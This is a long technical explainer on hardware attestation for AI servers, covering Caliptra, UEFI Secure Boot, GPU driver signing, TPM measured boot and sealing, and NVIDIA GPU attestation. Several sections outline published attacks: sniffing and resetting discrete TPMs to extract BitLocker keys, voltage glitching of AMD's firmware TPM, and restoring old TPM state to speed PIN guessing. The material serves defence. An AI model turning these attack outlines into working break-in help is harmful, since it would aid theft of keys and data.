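If stored data were encrypted with a key that changed with every update, new firmware couldn't decrypt what the old firmware had saved. Caliptra therefore has a separate "key ladder" that depends on the firmware's security version. Firmware at security version 7 can calculate the keys for version 7 and earlier, but not for version 8. Updated firmware can thus read old data, but an attacker who reinstalls version 7 can't read what version 8 saved.

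### When someone copies the secret at the factory

All of this depends on nobody else knowing the device secret. Someone who copied it during manufacture could derive the same identity keys and impersonate the chip from anywhere. The manufacturer's identity key is also permanent, so the chip can't replace it after a leak.

Field entropy is meant to protect a chip's identity if its factory secret is stolen. When a new chip arrives, its owner adds a random value to the fuses, registers the resulting identity key, and accepts only that key from then on. A thief who has only the factory secret can't calculate this key. CHIPS Alliance warns that the registration itself has to be secure, since the thief could otherwise register a forged key. The chip has only two 16-byte slots for these values, so a second-hand buyer may find both already full.

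A company renting a server gets less from this, because the operator adds the field entropy and registers the key. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a proposal from Google and AMD engineers that would let both tenants and operators install their own certificates on a device. The device would first prove its state and that it holds the new key. The group expects Caliptra to adopt the proposal.

### Services for the rest of the chip

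Caliptra stores measurements of the rest of the chip's firmware in registers that software can't simply overwrite. To add a measurement, it hashes the register's old value together with the new one:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every entry and on their order. Caliptra keeps two such registers for its own firmware. It clears the "current" register before each firmware update but not the "journey" register, which records everything that has run since the last cold boot. If a chip started with vulnerable firmware and then updated itself without a restart, only the journey register would show that the vulnerable firmware had run.

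Caliptra signs the recorded values on request to produce a quote that another party can check. It can also sign for other parts of the chip, including the one that answers SPDM requests. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a standard protocol for authenticating a device and reading its measurements. Caliptra also authenticates firmware for the rest of the chip by hashing an image and checking its signature.

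Caliptra can store only eight measurements before its main firmware is running. If the chip has more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next cold boot, because the record would be incomplete.

In passive mode, Caliptra has to rely on what the rest of the chip reports. If the chip's own start-up code sends the hash of good firmware and then runs something else, Caliptra will sign the false measurement. The specification lists this attack but gives no mitigation. Customers therefore also have to trust the chipmaker's start-up code, even though it may be closed source.

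### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

Soon after the 2022 announcement of Caliptra, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD to follow. Primary documents that name an accelerator shipping with Caliptra are hard to find.

Google comes closest to confirming that its AI accelerators use Caliptra. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra as the root of trust for measurement for "each silicon package". Taken literally, that would include Google's TPU accelerators, but the phrase describes an architecture, not a particular chip. AMD's white paper on the Instinct MI455X, which it launched in July 2026, describes a "silicon root of trust" without mentioning Caliptra. Microsoft has promoted Caliptra heavily, including in *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), but that doesn't establish whether its Maia accelerator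 uses it. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the company's own Foundation Security Processor as their root of trust.

A customer shouldn't assume that an accelerator contains Caliptra because its maker helped to found the project.

### Checking the host or checking the accelerator

The company with the 1-terabyte model cares more about whether it can check the accelerator at all, which differs a lot between vendors. Each vendor presumably signs its own accelerator's firmware, though none describes this in as much detail as NVIDIA does.

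| Accelerator | Firmware signer | Who checks the accelerator | What an outside customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google | Google's servers | In Private AI Compute, the server in front of the TPUs |
| AWS Trainium | AWS | AWS | Software in its own virtual machine |
| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft | Presumably Microsoft | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | AMD | In principle, anyone with an SPDM verifier | In principle, the GPU itself |

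Google's host root of trust is Titan, a separate low-power chip between a machine's boot flash and the rest of the machine. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains that Google puts it on servers, network equipment and other peripherals, and uses it to identify and measure them. The resulting identity and measurement evidence goes mainly to Google.

Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes users' private data on TPUs, indirectly extends the chain to outside users. A user's device connects to a frontend server, which opens encrypted channels to other servers, including those with TPUs. Google writes that these servers start work only after passing attestation, and that trust in the whole system is "transitive". The user's device therefore relies on Google's servers to have checked the TPU platform, rather than checking it itself.

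Google also had NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spend 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute. The review covered the TPU platform but left out the part that runs on AMD's confidential virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the consultants found that a relay that hides users' network addresses had a timing leak that could sometimes reveal who a user was. Google rated the risk as low. A review like this can find design flaws that attestation would miss, but users can't rely on it to check what a particular TPU server is running today.

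For Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud combines Titan with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The CPU and GPU can then produce evidence that traces back to Intel and NVIDIA, which is more useful to a customer who doesn't want to rely on the cloud operator's claims.

AWS builds its servers around Nitro, a set of its own cards and a security chip that handle storage, networking and firmware checks outside the main CPU. Customers can get a signed attestation document for a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine. The document contains hashes of the enclave's software but no measurements of the firmware on Trainium, the AWS accelerator. Its certificate chain ends at a root key that AWS controls. The document may be enough for a customer who trusts AWS and is worried about the customer's own administrators, but it is much less useful to one who wants protection from AWS.

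Most of the public detail about Microsoft's designs concerns the host server. Microsoft uses a design called Cerberus to protect the firmware of its servers' BMCs, and has worked with the chipmaker Nuvoton on a BMC with its own root of trust and DICE identity. Both would help against an attacker who tries to take over a server through its BMC, but neither gives a customer a signed statement from Microsoft's Maia accelerator.

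AMD sells its accelerators to many operators, so it has more reason to let outsiders check them. According to AMD, the MI455X supports SPDM and a trusted execution environment, can encrypt traffic between GPUs, and doesn't require a virtual machine to trust the host operating system. AMD's white paper credits SPDM with helping to keep untrusted firmware from running, which is a bit misleading. SPDM only carries messages about a device, and secure boot, which AMD (2026) lists separately, blocks the firmware. The white paper also doesn't explain where customers would get certificates and known-good measurements. Without those, a customer who received a report from the GPU would have nothing to compare it with.

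### What open designs show

Public source code lets people other than the vendor look for mistakes before a chip goes into production, which matters most for ROM code. CHIPS Alliance reports that outside auditors have reviewed Caliptra's circuit design, ROM and firmware, and for version 2.2 the non-profit lowRISC has worked with Google and Microsoft to extend the public tests. By contrast, outsiders studying NVIDIA's design couldn't determine which controller performs attestation.

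Sharing one design also keeps individual companies from adding to it. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that good security technologies often get worse as managers put other features inside the protected area. The founders therefore ruled out proprietary versions of Caliptra's firmware. However, a flaw in the shared ROM could affect chips from many companies at once, and none of them could patch it.

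If firmware is open and its build always gives the same output from the same source, a customer can check it without relying only on the vendor's word, by compiling the published code, hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the attestation report. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, which is about a security chip in the company's servers, argues that this sort of evidence makes trust "verifiable rather than contractual".

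Attestation covers the firmware but not the chip underneath it. Nothing measures the ROM or the circuits, because they do the measuring. A chipmaker could publish one design and manufacture another, or a factory could alter the layout, and the chip could still report all the expected hashes. Someone could open a chip and compare its circuits with the design, but this is slow and expensive, usually destroys the chip, and doesn't prove that the chip in a rented server matches the design.

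Even an honest chipmaker has to choose the right ROM files, because Caliptra's public repository also includes a "fake ROM" for speeding up simulations. The fake ROM skips the self-tests and normally the firmware check, and it presents a ready-made certificate chain that a careful verifier should reject. Customers can't tell from the repository which ROM is in a particular chip.

The manufacturer's certificate links the public design to the physical chip. By signing it, the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that nobody copied the chip's secret before it left the factory. The company renting the server has to trust the manufacturer on this whether the design is open or closed, but an open design lets it examine much more of what the manufacturer claims to have built than a proprietary one does.

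## Host secure boot, signed drivers and the trusted platform module

An accelerator's root of trust checks only the accelerator's own firmware. The GPU driver runs on the host CPU and loads after the CPU firmware, a boot loader and a kernel. An altered version of any of these could expose the model. On the rented server, the host-side checks run once when the operator's physical machine starts and again when the company's confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts with its own virtual firmware. The operator decides which software the physical machine accepts, but the company has more say over the CVM because it supplies the disk image.

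### The key databases behind UEFI Secure Boot

Most servers start with firmware that follows the UEFI standard, and UEFI Secure Boot is the part of the standard that blocks unapproved code. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, describes the four places where the firmware keeps its rules:

- The allow list (db) contains certificates and hashes of code that may run.
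- The deny list (dbx) contains certificates and hashes of code that may not.
- The key exchange keys (KEK) authorise changes to both lists.
- The platform key (PK) authorises changes to the KEK. Each machine has only one.

The deny list overrides the allow list, so a boot loader with a valid Microsoft signature won't run if its hash is on the deny list. Code that matches neither list won't run either. The server's manufacturer normally installs the platform key. Most machines have Microsoft's certificates in their KEK and allow list, because Microsoft signs boot software for Linux as well as Windows.

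Secure Boot checks start before the boot loader runs. Expansion cards can carry a small program called an option ROM, which the host CPU runs to set up the card. This program is separate from the firmware that runs on the card's own controllers. If an option ROM fails its check, the machine may still start without that card. For example, a server with a blocked storage controller could boot from another disk. The NSA warns that firmware in a fast-boot mode may skip some of these checks to save time.

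Next, the firmware checks the boot loader. On Linux this is usually shim, a small program signed by Microsoft. Shim has its own list of "machine owner keys", so a Linux distribution can sign its kernels itself instead of sending each one to Microsoft. Shim or a second boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel may then check its modules, pieces of code it loads while running. The GPU driver is one of these modules.

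Each of these stages can have bugs. BootHole was a flaw in GRUB, the usual Linux boot loader, that let an attacker run arbitrary code by supplying a malformed configuration file. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in Windows boot loaders to disable Secure Boot enforcement while the machine still reported it as on. The normal remedy is to put the vulnerable versions on the deny list, but many machines didn't have enough memory to hold the hashes of all the boot loaders that BlackLotus could exploit. In PKFail, manufacturers shipped machines with test platform keys, some of which had leaked. Anyone with the private half of a machine's platform key can authorise new key exchange keys and use them to rewrite both lists.

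Microsoft's 2011 KEK certificate, which signs updates to both the allow and deny lists, expired on 24 June 2026, according to a reprint of the company's notice titled *CVE-2026-21265 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*. A server that never received the 2023 replacement may miss later additions to the deny list and keep accepting boot loaders with known flaws.

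### Signing a GPU driver on Google Cloud

A kernel module runs with the kernel's full privileges, so one malicious module could undo all the earlier checks. Linux virtual machines on Google Cloud therefore reject any module without a trusted signature when Secure Boot is on. As Strzelczyk and Eidelman explain in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (2025), this is a particular problem for AI because GPU drivers usually aren't part of the operating system's official distribution. If the company installs NVIDIA's driver by hand, the kernel won't load it.

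The company can fix this by signing the driver with its own key and adding the matching certificate to the allow list. Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* gives a manual procedure:

1. Generate a key pair and a certificate.
2. Create a temporary virtual machine with Secure Boot off. It doesn't need a GPU.
3. Copy the keys to it, install the driver and sign the driver's modules.
4. Destroy the copies of the keys and shut the machine down.
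5. Make a disk image from its disk, with the certificate in the image's allow list.
6. Start GPU machines from this image with Secure Boot on.

Linux users often add a certificate with the mokutil tool, which requires them to confirm the change in a menu during the next start-up. That doesn't work on Google Cloud because its remote console can't send input to the menu, so the company has to add the certificate when it creates the image. Google Cloud's *Creating custom shielded images* warns that custom certificates replace the default ones instead of adding to them. The procedure includes four Microsoft certificates along with the company's because the firmware would otherwise reject the standard Linux boot loader.

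A company that signs its own boot loader could leave out the Microsoft certificates. This would be stricter, because those certificates approve boot software for many operating systems the company does not intend to run.

Any certificate on the allow list can approve boot loaders as well as drivers, so anyone who stole the driver certificate's private key could sign both. Google's sample command also makes the certificate valid for 36,500 days, or about a century. The temporary build machine is another weak point because it runs with Secure Boot off. If malware replaced the driver there before step 3, the company would sign the malware.

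On Ubuntu, the company can avoid managing a key by installing NVIDIA modules signed by Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher. It then has to use a driver version that Canonical has packaged, and it can't rely on DKMS, a tool that automatically rebuilds modules for each new kernel, because by default the rebuilt modules lack a suitable signature.

Secure Boot is off by default on Google's virtual machines, so a company could complete all these steps and still forget to turn it on. Google also creates the private key behind the default platform key. A customer can supply a different platform key, but the firmware that enforces Secure Boot still runs on Google's infrastructure. A customer who doesn't trust the operator therefore needs remote evidence of what software started.

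### What NVIDIA's driver measurement covers

The GPU's own attestation report includes a "driver" measurement, which seems to provide some of this evidence. The verifier compares it with NVIDIA's published list of known-good values, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). However, a developer reported in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* that the RIM check still passed on a Hopper system after they compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module.

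According to a reply in the thread, the measurement covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU signs measurements of this firmware, its VBIOS and its fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". An altered driver could load genuine firmware, pass the GPU check and then copy the weights sent through it.

The company has to measure the kernel driver from the host. The developer in the thread suggested two Linux features. The first is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The kernel uses it to hash chosen files, including modules, before using them, and adds the hashes to the boot record. IMA relies on a kernel that hasn't been tampered with, so the record must also include a hash of the kernel taken at an earlier boot stage.

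The other is dm-verity, which protects a whole read-only disk. It hashes each block of the disk, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. When the kernel reads a block, it checks the block against this tree of hashes, and the read fails if the data has changed. The kernel must get the root hash from a source an attacker can't change, or the attacker could replace both the disk and the hash.

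In a CVM, the CPU's launch measurement can provide this protection. The CPU hashes the virtual machine's initial memory and includes the hash in a signed report. With AMD's SEV-SNP, however, the measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, as Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2025), their survey of confidential computing in public clouds. The operator could then start the expected firmware with a different kernel and still get the expected measurement.

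An extension called measured direct boot closes this gap. The hypervisor puts hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line into a table inside the virtual firmware. The firmware checks each component against the table before using it. The hypervisor could enter false hashes, but the table is part of the memory that the CPU measures, so a false entry would change the launch measurement. If the company puts the dm-verity root hash on the command line, the launch measurement also covers that hash, which fixes the contents of every file on the disk, including the driver.

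Intel's TDX also has four registers for measurements that the virtual machine makes after launch. The virtual firmware and later stages use them to record the kernel, its command line and other start-up data.

### Measured boot with a TPM

Physical servers keep a similar record in a trusted platform module (TPM). A typical TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a chosen value to the registers that hold the boot record. It can only extend them, using the same kind of rule as Caliptra's measurement registers:

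new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here || means joining the two values end to end. The registers return to their starting values only when the TPM resets. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used open-source version of UEFI firmware, explains what goes where. The most relevant registers for an AI server are these:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
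| 0 | Firmware from the server's manufacturer |
| 2 | Third-party code, such as the option ROM on a plug-in card |
| 4 | The boot loader |
| 7 | Secure Boot's keys and lists, and the certificates that approved each component |
| 8–15 | The operating system (IMA uses 10 by default) |

The firmware leaves out of its measurements anything that changes between boots, such as the time, or identifies one machine, such as its serial number. Otherwise nobody could publish a known-good value. It does record some weakened settings. For instance, turning off protection against direct memory access by devices changes register 7.

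A verifier has to choose which TPM registers to check. The NSA notes that TPM attestation can work without any data on Secure Boot, and that administrators may wrongly assume Secure Boot is on because attestation is. To find out whether Secure Boot is on, the verifier has to request register 7 and check its value.

The registers show that something changed, but not what. The firmware and operating system therefore also keep an event log, which lists each measurement in order. A malicious kernel could edit this log because it is in ordinary memory, so the verifier checks it against the registers.

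This toy version uses two-digit hashes and a single register. The TPM extends the register by appending the measurement's digits to the old value and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The company expects a boot loader with hash 17, a kernel with hash 52 and a driver with hash 38. In the last column, someone has replaced the driver with one whose hash is 44.

| Event | Genuine driver | Altered driver |
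|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| Boot loader (17) | 0017 mod 97 = 17 | 0017 mod 97 = 17 |
| Kernel (52) | 1752 mod 97 = 06 | 1752 mod 97 = 06 |
| Driver (38 or 44) | 0638 mod 97 = 56 | 0644 mod 97 = 62 |

Suppose the operator sends the company the unaltered log for the altered machine: 17, 52, 44. The company repeats the calculation and gets 62, which matches the register, so the log is accurate. But 44 isn't on the company's list of known drivers, so the company knows which component to investigate. If the operator changes the last entry to 38, the calculation gives 56, which doesn't match the 62 in the register, so the company knows that the log is false.

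The toy hash is weak enough that the altered driver could hide by extending the register with a fourth measurement, 64. This would return the register to the expected value, since 6264 mod 97 = 56. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a measurement.

### Signing the registers

The company also needs to know that the register value came from a real TPM. It sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a quote, which is a signed statement containing the nonce and the chosen register values. The TPM signs the quote with a restricted attestation key, which can sign quotes the TPM produces but not arbitrary data from software, so the operator can't write a false quote and have the TPM sign it.

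A verifier trusts an attestation key by linking it to the TPM's endorsement key, which leaves the factory with a manufacturer's certificate. The endorsement key can decrypt but not sign, so it can't certify the attestation key directly. Instead, as Wisehart describes, the verifier uses the public endorsement key to encrypt a secret and sends it to the machine in a message that also identifies the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both the private endorsement key and that attestation key. A machine that returns the secret therefore has access to a genuine TPM that holds the attestation key.

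A server often needs a third key to identify itself to other machines on a network. This key has to sign ordinary data, so malware on the server could misuse it. Wisehart proposes making the key usable only when the registers hold known-good values. A server that starts with bad software then can't use the key, and other machines will refuse to talk to it. Malware that arrives after a good start can still use the key but can't copy it.

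### A hierarchy of keys and a sealed disk

A TPM has very little permanent storage, so it keeps most keys outside the chip in encrypted form. When software requests a new key, the TPM generates one, encrypts the private half under a storage root key that never leaves the TPM, and returns the result as a file. The software can save this file on any disk. To use the key, it loads the file back into the TPM, which decrypts it internally. The new key can also encrypt other keys, forming a hierarchy with the storage root key at the top. Files copied to another machine are useless there because that machine's TPM has a different root key.

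A TPM can protect data in the same way by sealing a secret, which means encrypting it together with a policy and decrypting it later only if the policy is satisfied. The secret is often a disk key, and the policy often requires certain registers to contain certain values. In the toy example, the company could seal its disk key with a policy that requires the register to contain 56. After a start with the altered driver, the register would contain 62, so the TPM would not decrypt the key and the disk would stay locked.

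A genuine update has the same effect. Suppose NVIDIA releases a new driver with hash 61. The register now ends at 0661 mod 97 = 79, so the TPM does not release the key, even to the machine's rightful owner. The owner then needs a recovery key stored elsewhere.

How often this happens depends on the registers in the policy. Register 7 records which certificate approved a component, not the component's hash, so a new boot loader signed under the same certificate leaves it unchanged. This makes a policy on register 7 convenient, but it also means the policy won't detect a boot loader replaced by another signed under that certificate. wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* gives the example of a secret that fails to unseal from register 7 after an operating system update. On TianoCore's account, that would require the update to change Secure Boot's lists or use a different certificate.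 The move from 2011 to 2023 certificates does that on many machines.

A signed policy allows updates without giving up exact measurements. The manual page tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)* shows the commands, which would work like this for the company:

1. The company creates a signing key pair and keeps the private key away from the server.
2. It seals the disk key under a policy that accepts any register value approved with that private key.
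3. Before installing the new driver, it calculates the register value, 79, and signs an approval for it.
4. At the next start, the server gives the approval to the TPM. The TPM checks the signature, checks that the register really contains 79, and releases the disk key.

The company never has to reseal the disk key, and it can approve the update for a thousand identical servers with one signature. Wisehart mentions that the server can instead hold the signing key and approve its own updates. This is simpler, but an attacker who takes over the server might then be able to approve a malicious driver.

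An old approval stays valid, just as the signature on old firmware does. If the previous driver has a security flaw, an attacker could reinstall it and unlock the disk with that driver's old approval. The company can prevent this by adding a TPM counter to the policy. When it raises the counter, approvals for the old count stop working. The counter works like the rollback fuses in a GPU, but it is only as reliable as the TPM's storage.

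### The key leaves the TPM

Sealing protects a disk key only until the machine starts. Once the registers match the expected values, the TPM releases the key to the operating system, which keeps it in ordinary memory to decrypt the disk. The operator of the rented server can copy the key from that memory unless the operating system runs inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

The company could keep a signing key inside the TPM permanently, because the TPM can make signatures itself. Doing the same with the key for the 1-terabyte model isn't practical, because a TPM is much too slow to decrypt the weights. The CPU or GPU has to decrypt them, so it needs the key.

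### Tapping and resetting a discrete TPM

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, often certified to resist physical tampering. But it has to send an unsealed key to the CPU over a bus, a set of electrical connections on the board. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes using a programmable chip that cost about NZ$40 to read the key for BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, from this bus. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico* reports that the same attack took 43 seconds on a laptop in 2024, using a Raspberry Pi Pico.

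TPMs can encrypt sensitive data on the bus, but only if software requests it. Bureau Veritas compared BitLocker with several Linux disk-encryption tools in *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* and found that this encryption wasn't used in practice. Dell defends its choice of discrete TPMs partly because their factory-installed endorsement keys can support encrypted sessions.

Encryption doesn't stop an attack that resets the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires that a TPM never reset without the host resetting too. If the TPM resets alone, its registers go back to zero while the attacker's software is still running, and that software can then record any measurements the attacker chooses.

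*Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) describes extracting the BitLocker key from the TPM of a Lenovo laptop and of a desktop with an ASRock motherboard. The researchers started each machine from a Linux USB stick, which Secure Boot allows because the boot loader has a Microsoft signature, and saved the event log. They then reset the TPM's registers to zero by briefly grounding a reset line on the laptop and disconnecting the TPM's power on the desktop. Finally, they replayed the log, replacing the certificate that Linux had used with the one that Windows would have used, and the TPM released the key. The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access per machine and needed only the USB stick and jumper cables.

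Encrypting the bus doesn't help here because the attacker's own Linux system can open a valid encrypted session. Bernhard Kauer found a version of this attack in 2004 and noted that it breaks remote attestation as well as sealing. The operator of the rented server could therefore start a malicious kernel, reset the TPM, replay the approved kernel's measurements and request a quote. The company would receive a quote with a genuine signature, its own fresh nonce and the expected values.

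Werling, Zahin and Seifert recommend adding a PIN or password to existing machines, so that the TPM requires more than the right register values. This works well for a stolen laptop but is much less useful for a rented server, which usually has to restart unattended and whose operator might be the attacker. For new machines, they recommend building the TPM into the main processor or chipset, where its connections are hard to reach. Some boards may also link the two resets well enough to block the attack, though neither board they tried did.

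### Firmware TPMs and their stored state

A firmware TPM runs as software on a security processor inside the CPU or chipset, so it has no exposed bus to the CPU. However, its secrets are only as secure as that processor. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the security processor's voltage at precise moments until it ran their code. They then extracted a secret unique to the chip and used it to decrypt the TPM's entire stored state. An attacker would need two to three hours of physical access to the machine.

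This gave the attackers all the keys, regardless of register values or PINs, because they no longer needed the TPM to release them. BitLocker with a PIN kept some protection, since its disk key also depends on the PIN itself, but the attackers could now make unlimited guesses. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll lost all protection because it relied on the TPM to check the PIN. A long passphrase without any TPM would have been safer than a short PIN with this TPM.

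Firmware TPMs have no permanent storage of their own, so they save their state, encrypted, in the flash chip that holds the motherboard's firmware. An attacker can't read this state but can copy it and put the old copy back later. Doing so returns the TPM's count of wrong PINs, which is part of the state, to its earlier value.

Many newer machines have flash chips with a counter that can only go up, so that the processor can recognise an old copy of their contents. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around this protection. The researchers disturbed the voltage of Winbond flash chips to extract the key that authenticates counter messages, which let them forge the counter's value. AMD's controller didn't check that the counter had increased, so a small device on the bus could block the increase unnoticed. Two AMD desktops without such a flash chip accepted old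 copies directly.

The effect on PINs is large. After 32 failures, Windows normally allows one guess every ten minutes. At that rate, a six-digit PIN takes up to

1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 19 years.

By repeatedly restoring the old state, the researchers made about 34 guesses a minute against BitLocker on an Intel laptop, which reduces the maximum time to guess the PIN to about 20 days. None of the hardware companies has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft responded by raising the recommended minimum PIN length for Windows Hello, its login system, from four digits to six. An eight-digit PIN would take up to five and a half years to guess at the same speed.

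These results weaken the 2025 advice to move the TPM into the processor, but they don't reverse it for servers. Restoring old TPM state removes the limit on PIN guesses, but it doesn't forge the boot registers, which an unattended server mainly depends on. It would probably also defeat a counter meant to retire old policy approvals, because the TPM saves that counter in the same state. The voltage attack of 2023 is more serious, but it takes more skill and time than grounding a pin. The experiments used only laptops and desktops, so it isn't clear how well the attacks would work on server boards.

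### Virtual TPMs

A cloud provider can't share one physical TPM among many customers, so it usually gives each virtual machine a virtual TPM, a program that behaves like the chip. If this program runs on the host, the host's administrator controls it. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) notes that commands to a typical virtual TPM pass through the untrusted hypervisor. Eisoldt and colleagues write that its permanent storage is typically a file on the host. Providers often encrypt the file, but encryption alone doesn't stop someone from restoring an old copy.

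Virtual TPMs can also inherit software flaws. CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (June 2025) reported a bug in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code that could let an attacker who can send commands to a TPM expose sensitive data or stop the TPM from working. Debian's *CVE-2025-2884* points to a separate entry for the same bug in libtpms, a library for building software TPMs. However, a provider can patch a virtual TPM more easily than a chip.

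Google's virtual TPM relies on isolation that Google provides, so it gives little protection against a dishonest operator, who could change the registers, copy the keys or sign a false quote.

A better design runs the virtual TPM inside the CVM, where the CPU's memory encryption protects it from the host. SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, and the virtual TPM can run at the highest one, where the customer's kernel, running at a lower level, can't access it. If that kernel becomes malicious, it can't rewrite the record of how it started. The company can check the virtual TPM through the CPU's launch measurement and then rely on its quotes to verify the kernel and driver.

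The 2023 e-vTPM design also avoids the problem of stored state by not keeping any. Each start creates a new virtual TPM with new keys, so the host has no old copy to restore. But the new TPM can't unseal a disk key sealed before the restart, so the company has to check the new evidence and send the key again each time.

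## How a GPU proves its firmware state to a remote verifier

The CPU's launch measurement and a virtual TPM let the company check the software in its confidential virtual machine (CVM), but not the firmware on the eight GPUs. Each NVIDIA GPU has its own identity key and signs its own report, which a verifier compares with values NVIDIA publishes. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for a single GPU is identical on Hopper and Blackwell, so what researchers have learned from the H100 should largely apply to the B200.

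### One attestation from start to finish

Gu and colleagues extracted reports and certificates from an H100 by intercepting calls in the driver and in NVIDIA's attestation tools. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives NVIDIA's own description of the exchange. Put together, an attestation goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits.
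2. Software in the CVM collects the GPU's certificate chain.
3. The verifier checks the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks NVIDIA's status service whether any of the certificates has been withdrawn.
4. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce, its measurements, and the versions of its firmware and driver.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
6. The verifier uses the version numbers to fetch two lists of reference values from NVIDIA, and checks the signatures on those too.
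7. The verifier compares the measurements with the lists. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

In Nertney's description, NVIDIA's software on the customer's side generates the nonce. That works when the same software also checks the GPU's response. But the company's key service runs elsewhere, so it should generate the nonce itself and send it to the CVM. Otherwise, it can't rule out a replay. One nonce can serve all eight GPUs. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), two GPUs signed the same 256-bit nonce.

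### Five certificates and two keys

The chain that Gu and colleagues found has five certificates:

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's key for the GPU model | The driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root key | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | The verifier's own copy |

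During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses. Nertney describes it as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key and writes that NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half. Customers cannot verify that those copies are destroyed.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key that is separate from this identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. It certifies the attestation key with the identity key, and the certificate includes an identifier for the firmware. The verifier checks that this identifier matches the report.

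It is less clear which part of the GPU holds the identity key. Gu and colleagues tie the identity certificate to the boot ROM of the GPU system processor (GSP), but elsewhere in the same study write that only the SEC2 security controller can access the key. The verifier performs the same checks either way.

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with the genuine one. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the driver could create a new root key and build a chain of valid signatures from it, through fake model and provisioner keys, down to a fake GPU. The fake model certificate fails when checked against the genuine root certificate.

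The verifier then uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the issuers whether the certificates have been revoked. In Intel's sample, the GPU's certificates expire on 31 December 9999, which is effectively never. If a thief extracted one GPU's identity key and used it to run a fake GPU in software, NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate to stop the fake from passing verification everywhere.

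The operator of the rented server controls the network that carries these status requests. NVIDIA's service signs its answers, and each answer should contain a nonce from the request, so the operator can't forge a "good" answer or replay an old one. The operator can still block the request, which would defeat revocation if the verifier treated no answer as a good answer.

### The report and its reference values

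The report is an SPDM 1.1 measurements message, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its older Python verifier. Gu and colleagues found 64 records in it, each containing a measurement specification, a size and a hash of a component or configuration. The records are followed by what SPDM calls opaque data, a block whose contents the manufacturer defines. NVIDIA uses it to identify the driver and the VBIOS. The "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver itself.

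NVIDIA releases VBIOS and driver updates separately, so the verifier needs a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) for each. Anyone can get these from a public NVIDIA service. An IETF wiki page shows how to query it, with identifiers such as these:

- NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05
- NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001

GH100 is the chip in the H100. The end of the second identifier is the VBIOS version, 96.00.5E.00.01, without its dots.

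The wiki page also analyses one complete manifest, for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card. It contains only one configuration value and four SHA-512 hashes. The GPU manifests use a different, XML-based format. The IETF page criticises the network card's manifest because its reference values don't identify the product they belong to. Software has to infer the product from the surrounding file, which is awkward for a verifier that combines manifests from several manufacturers.

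Before using a manifest, the verifier checks its format, version number, signature and the certificates behind that signature, again with its own copy of the root. Then it compares each record with the values the manifests allow. If record 9 contains the hash 5c (shortened here to two digits) and the VBIOS manifest allows 5c or 61, that record passes. If record 10 contains e8 and the driver manifest allows only e3, the GPU fails, even if everything else matches. The verifier also checks that the two manifests don't both have an active value for the same record number.

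A match shows that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA published under that version number, but that version may be old and have known flaws. When the IETF page's example query ran in April 2025, NVIDIA's service still offered the manifest for driver 535.104.05, although Gu and colleagues were already using drivers from the 550 and 570 series.

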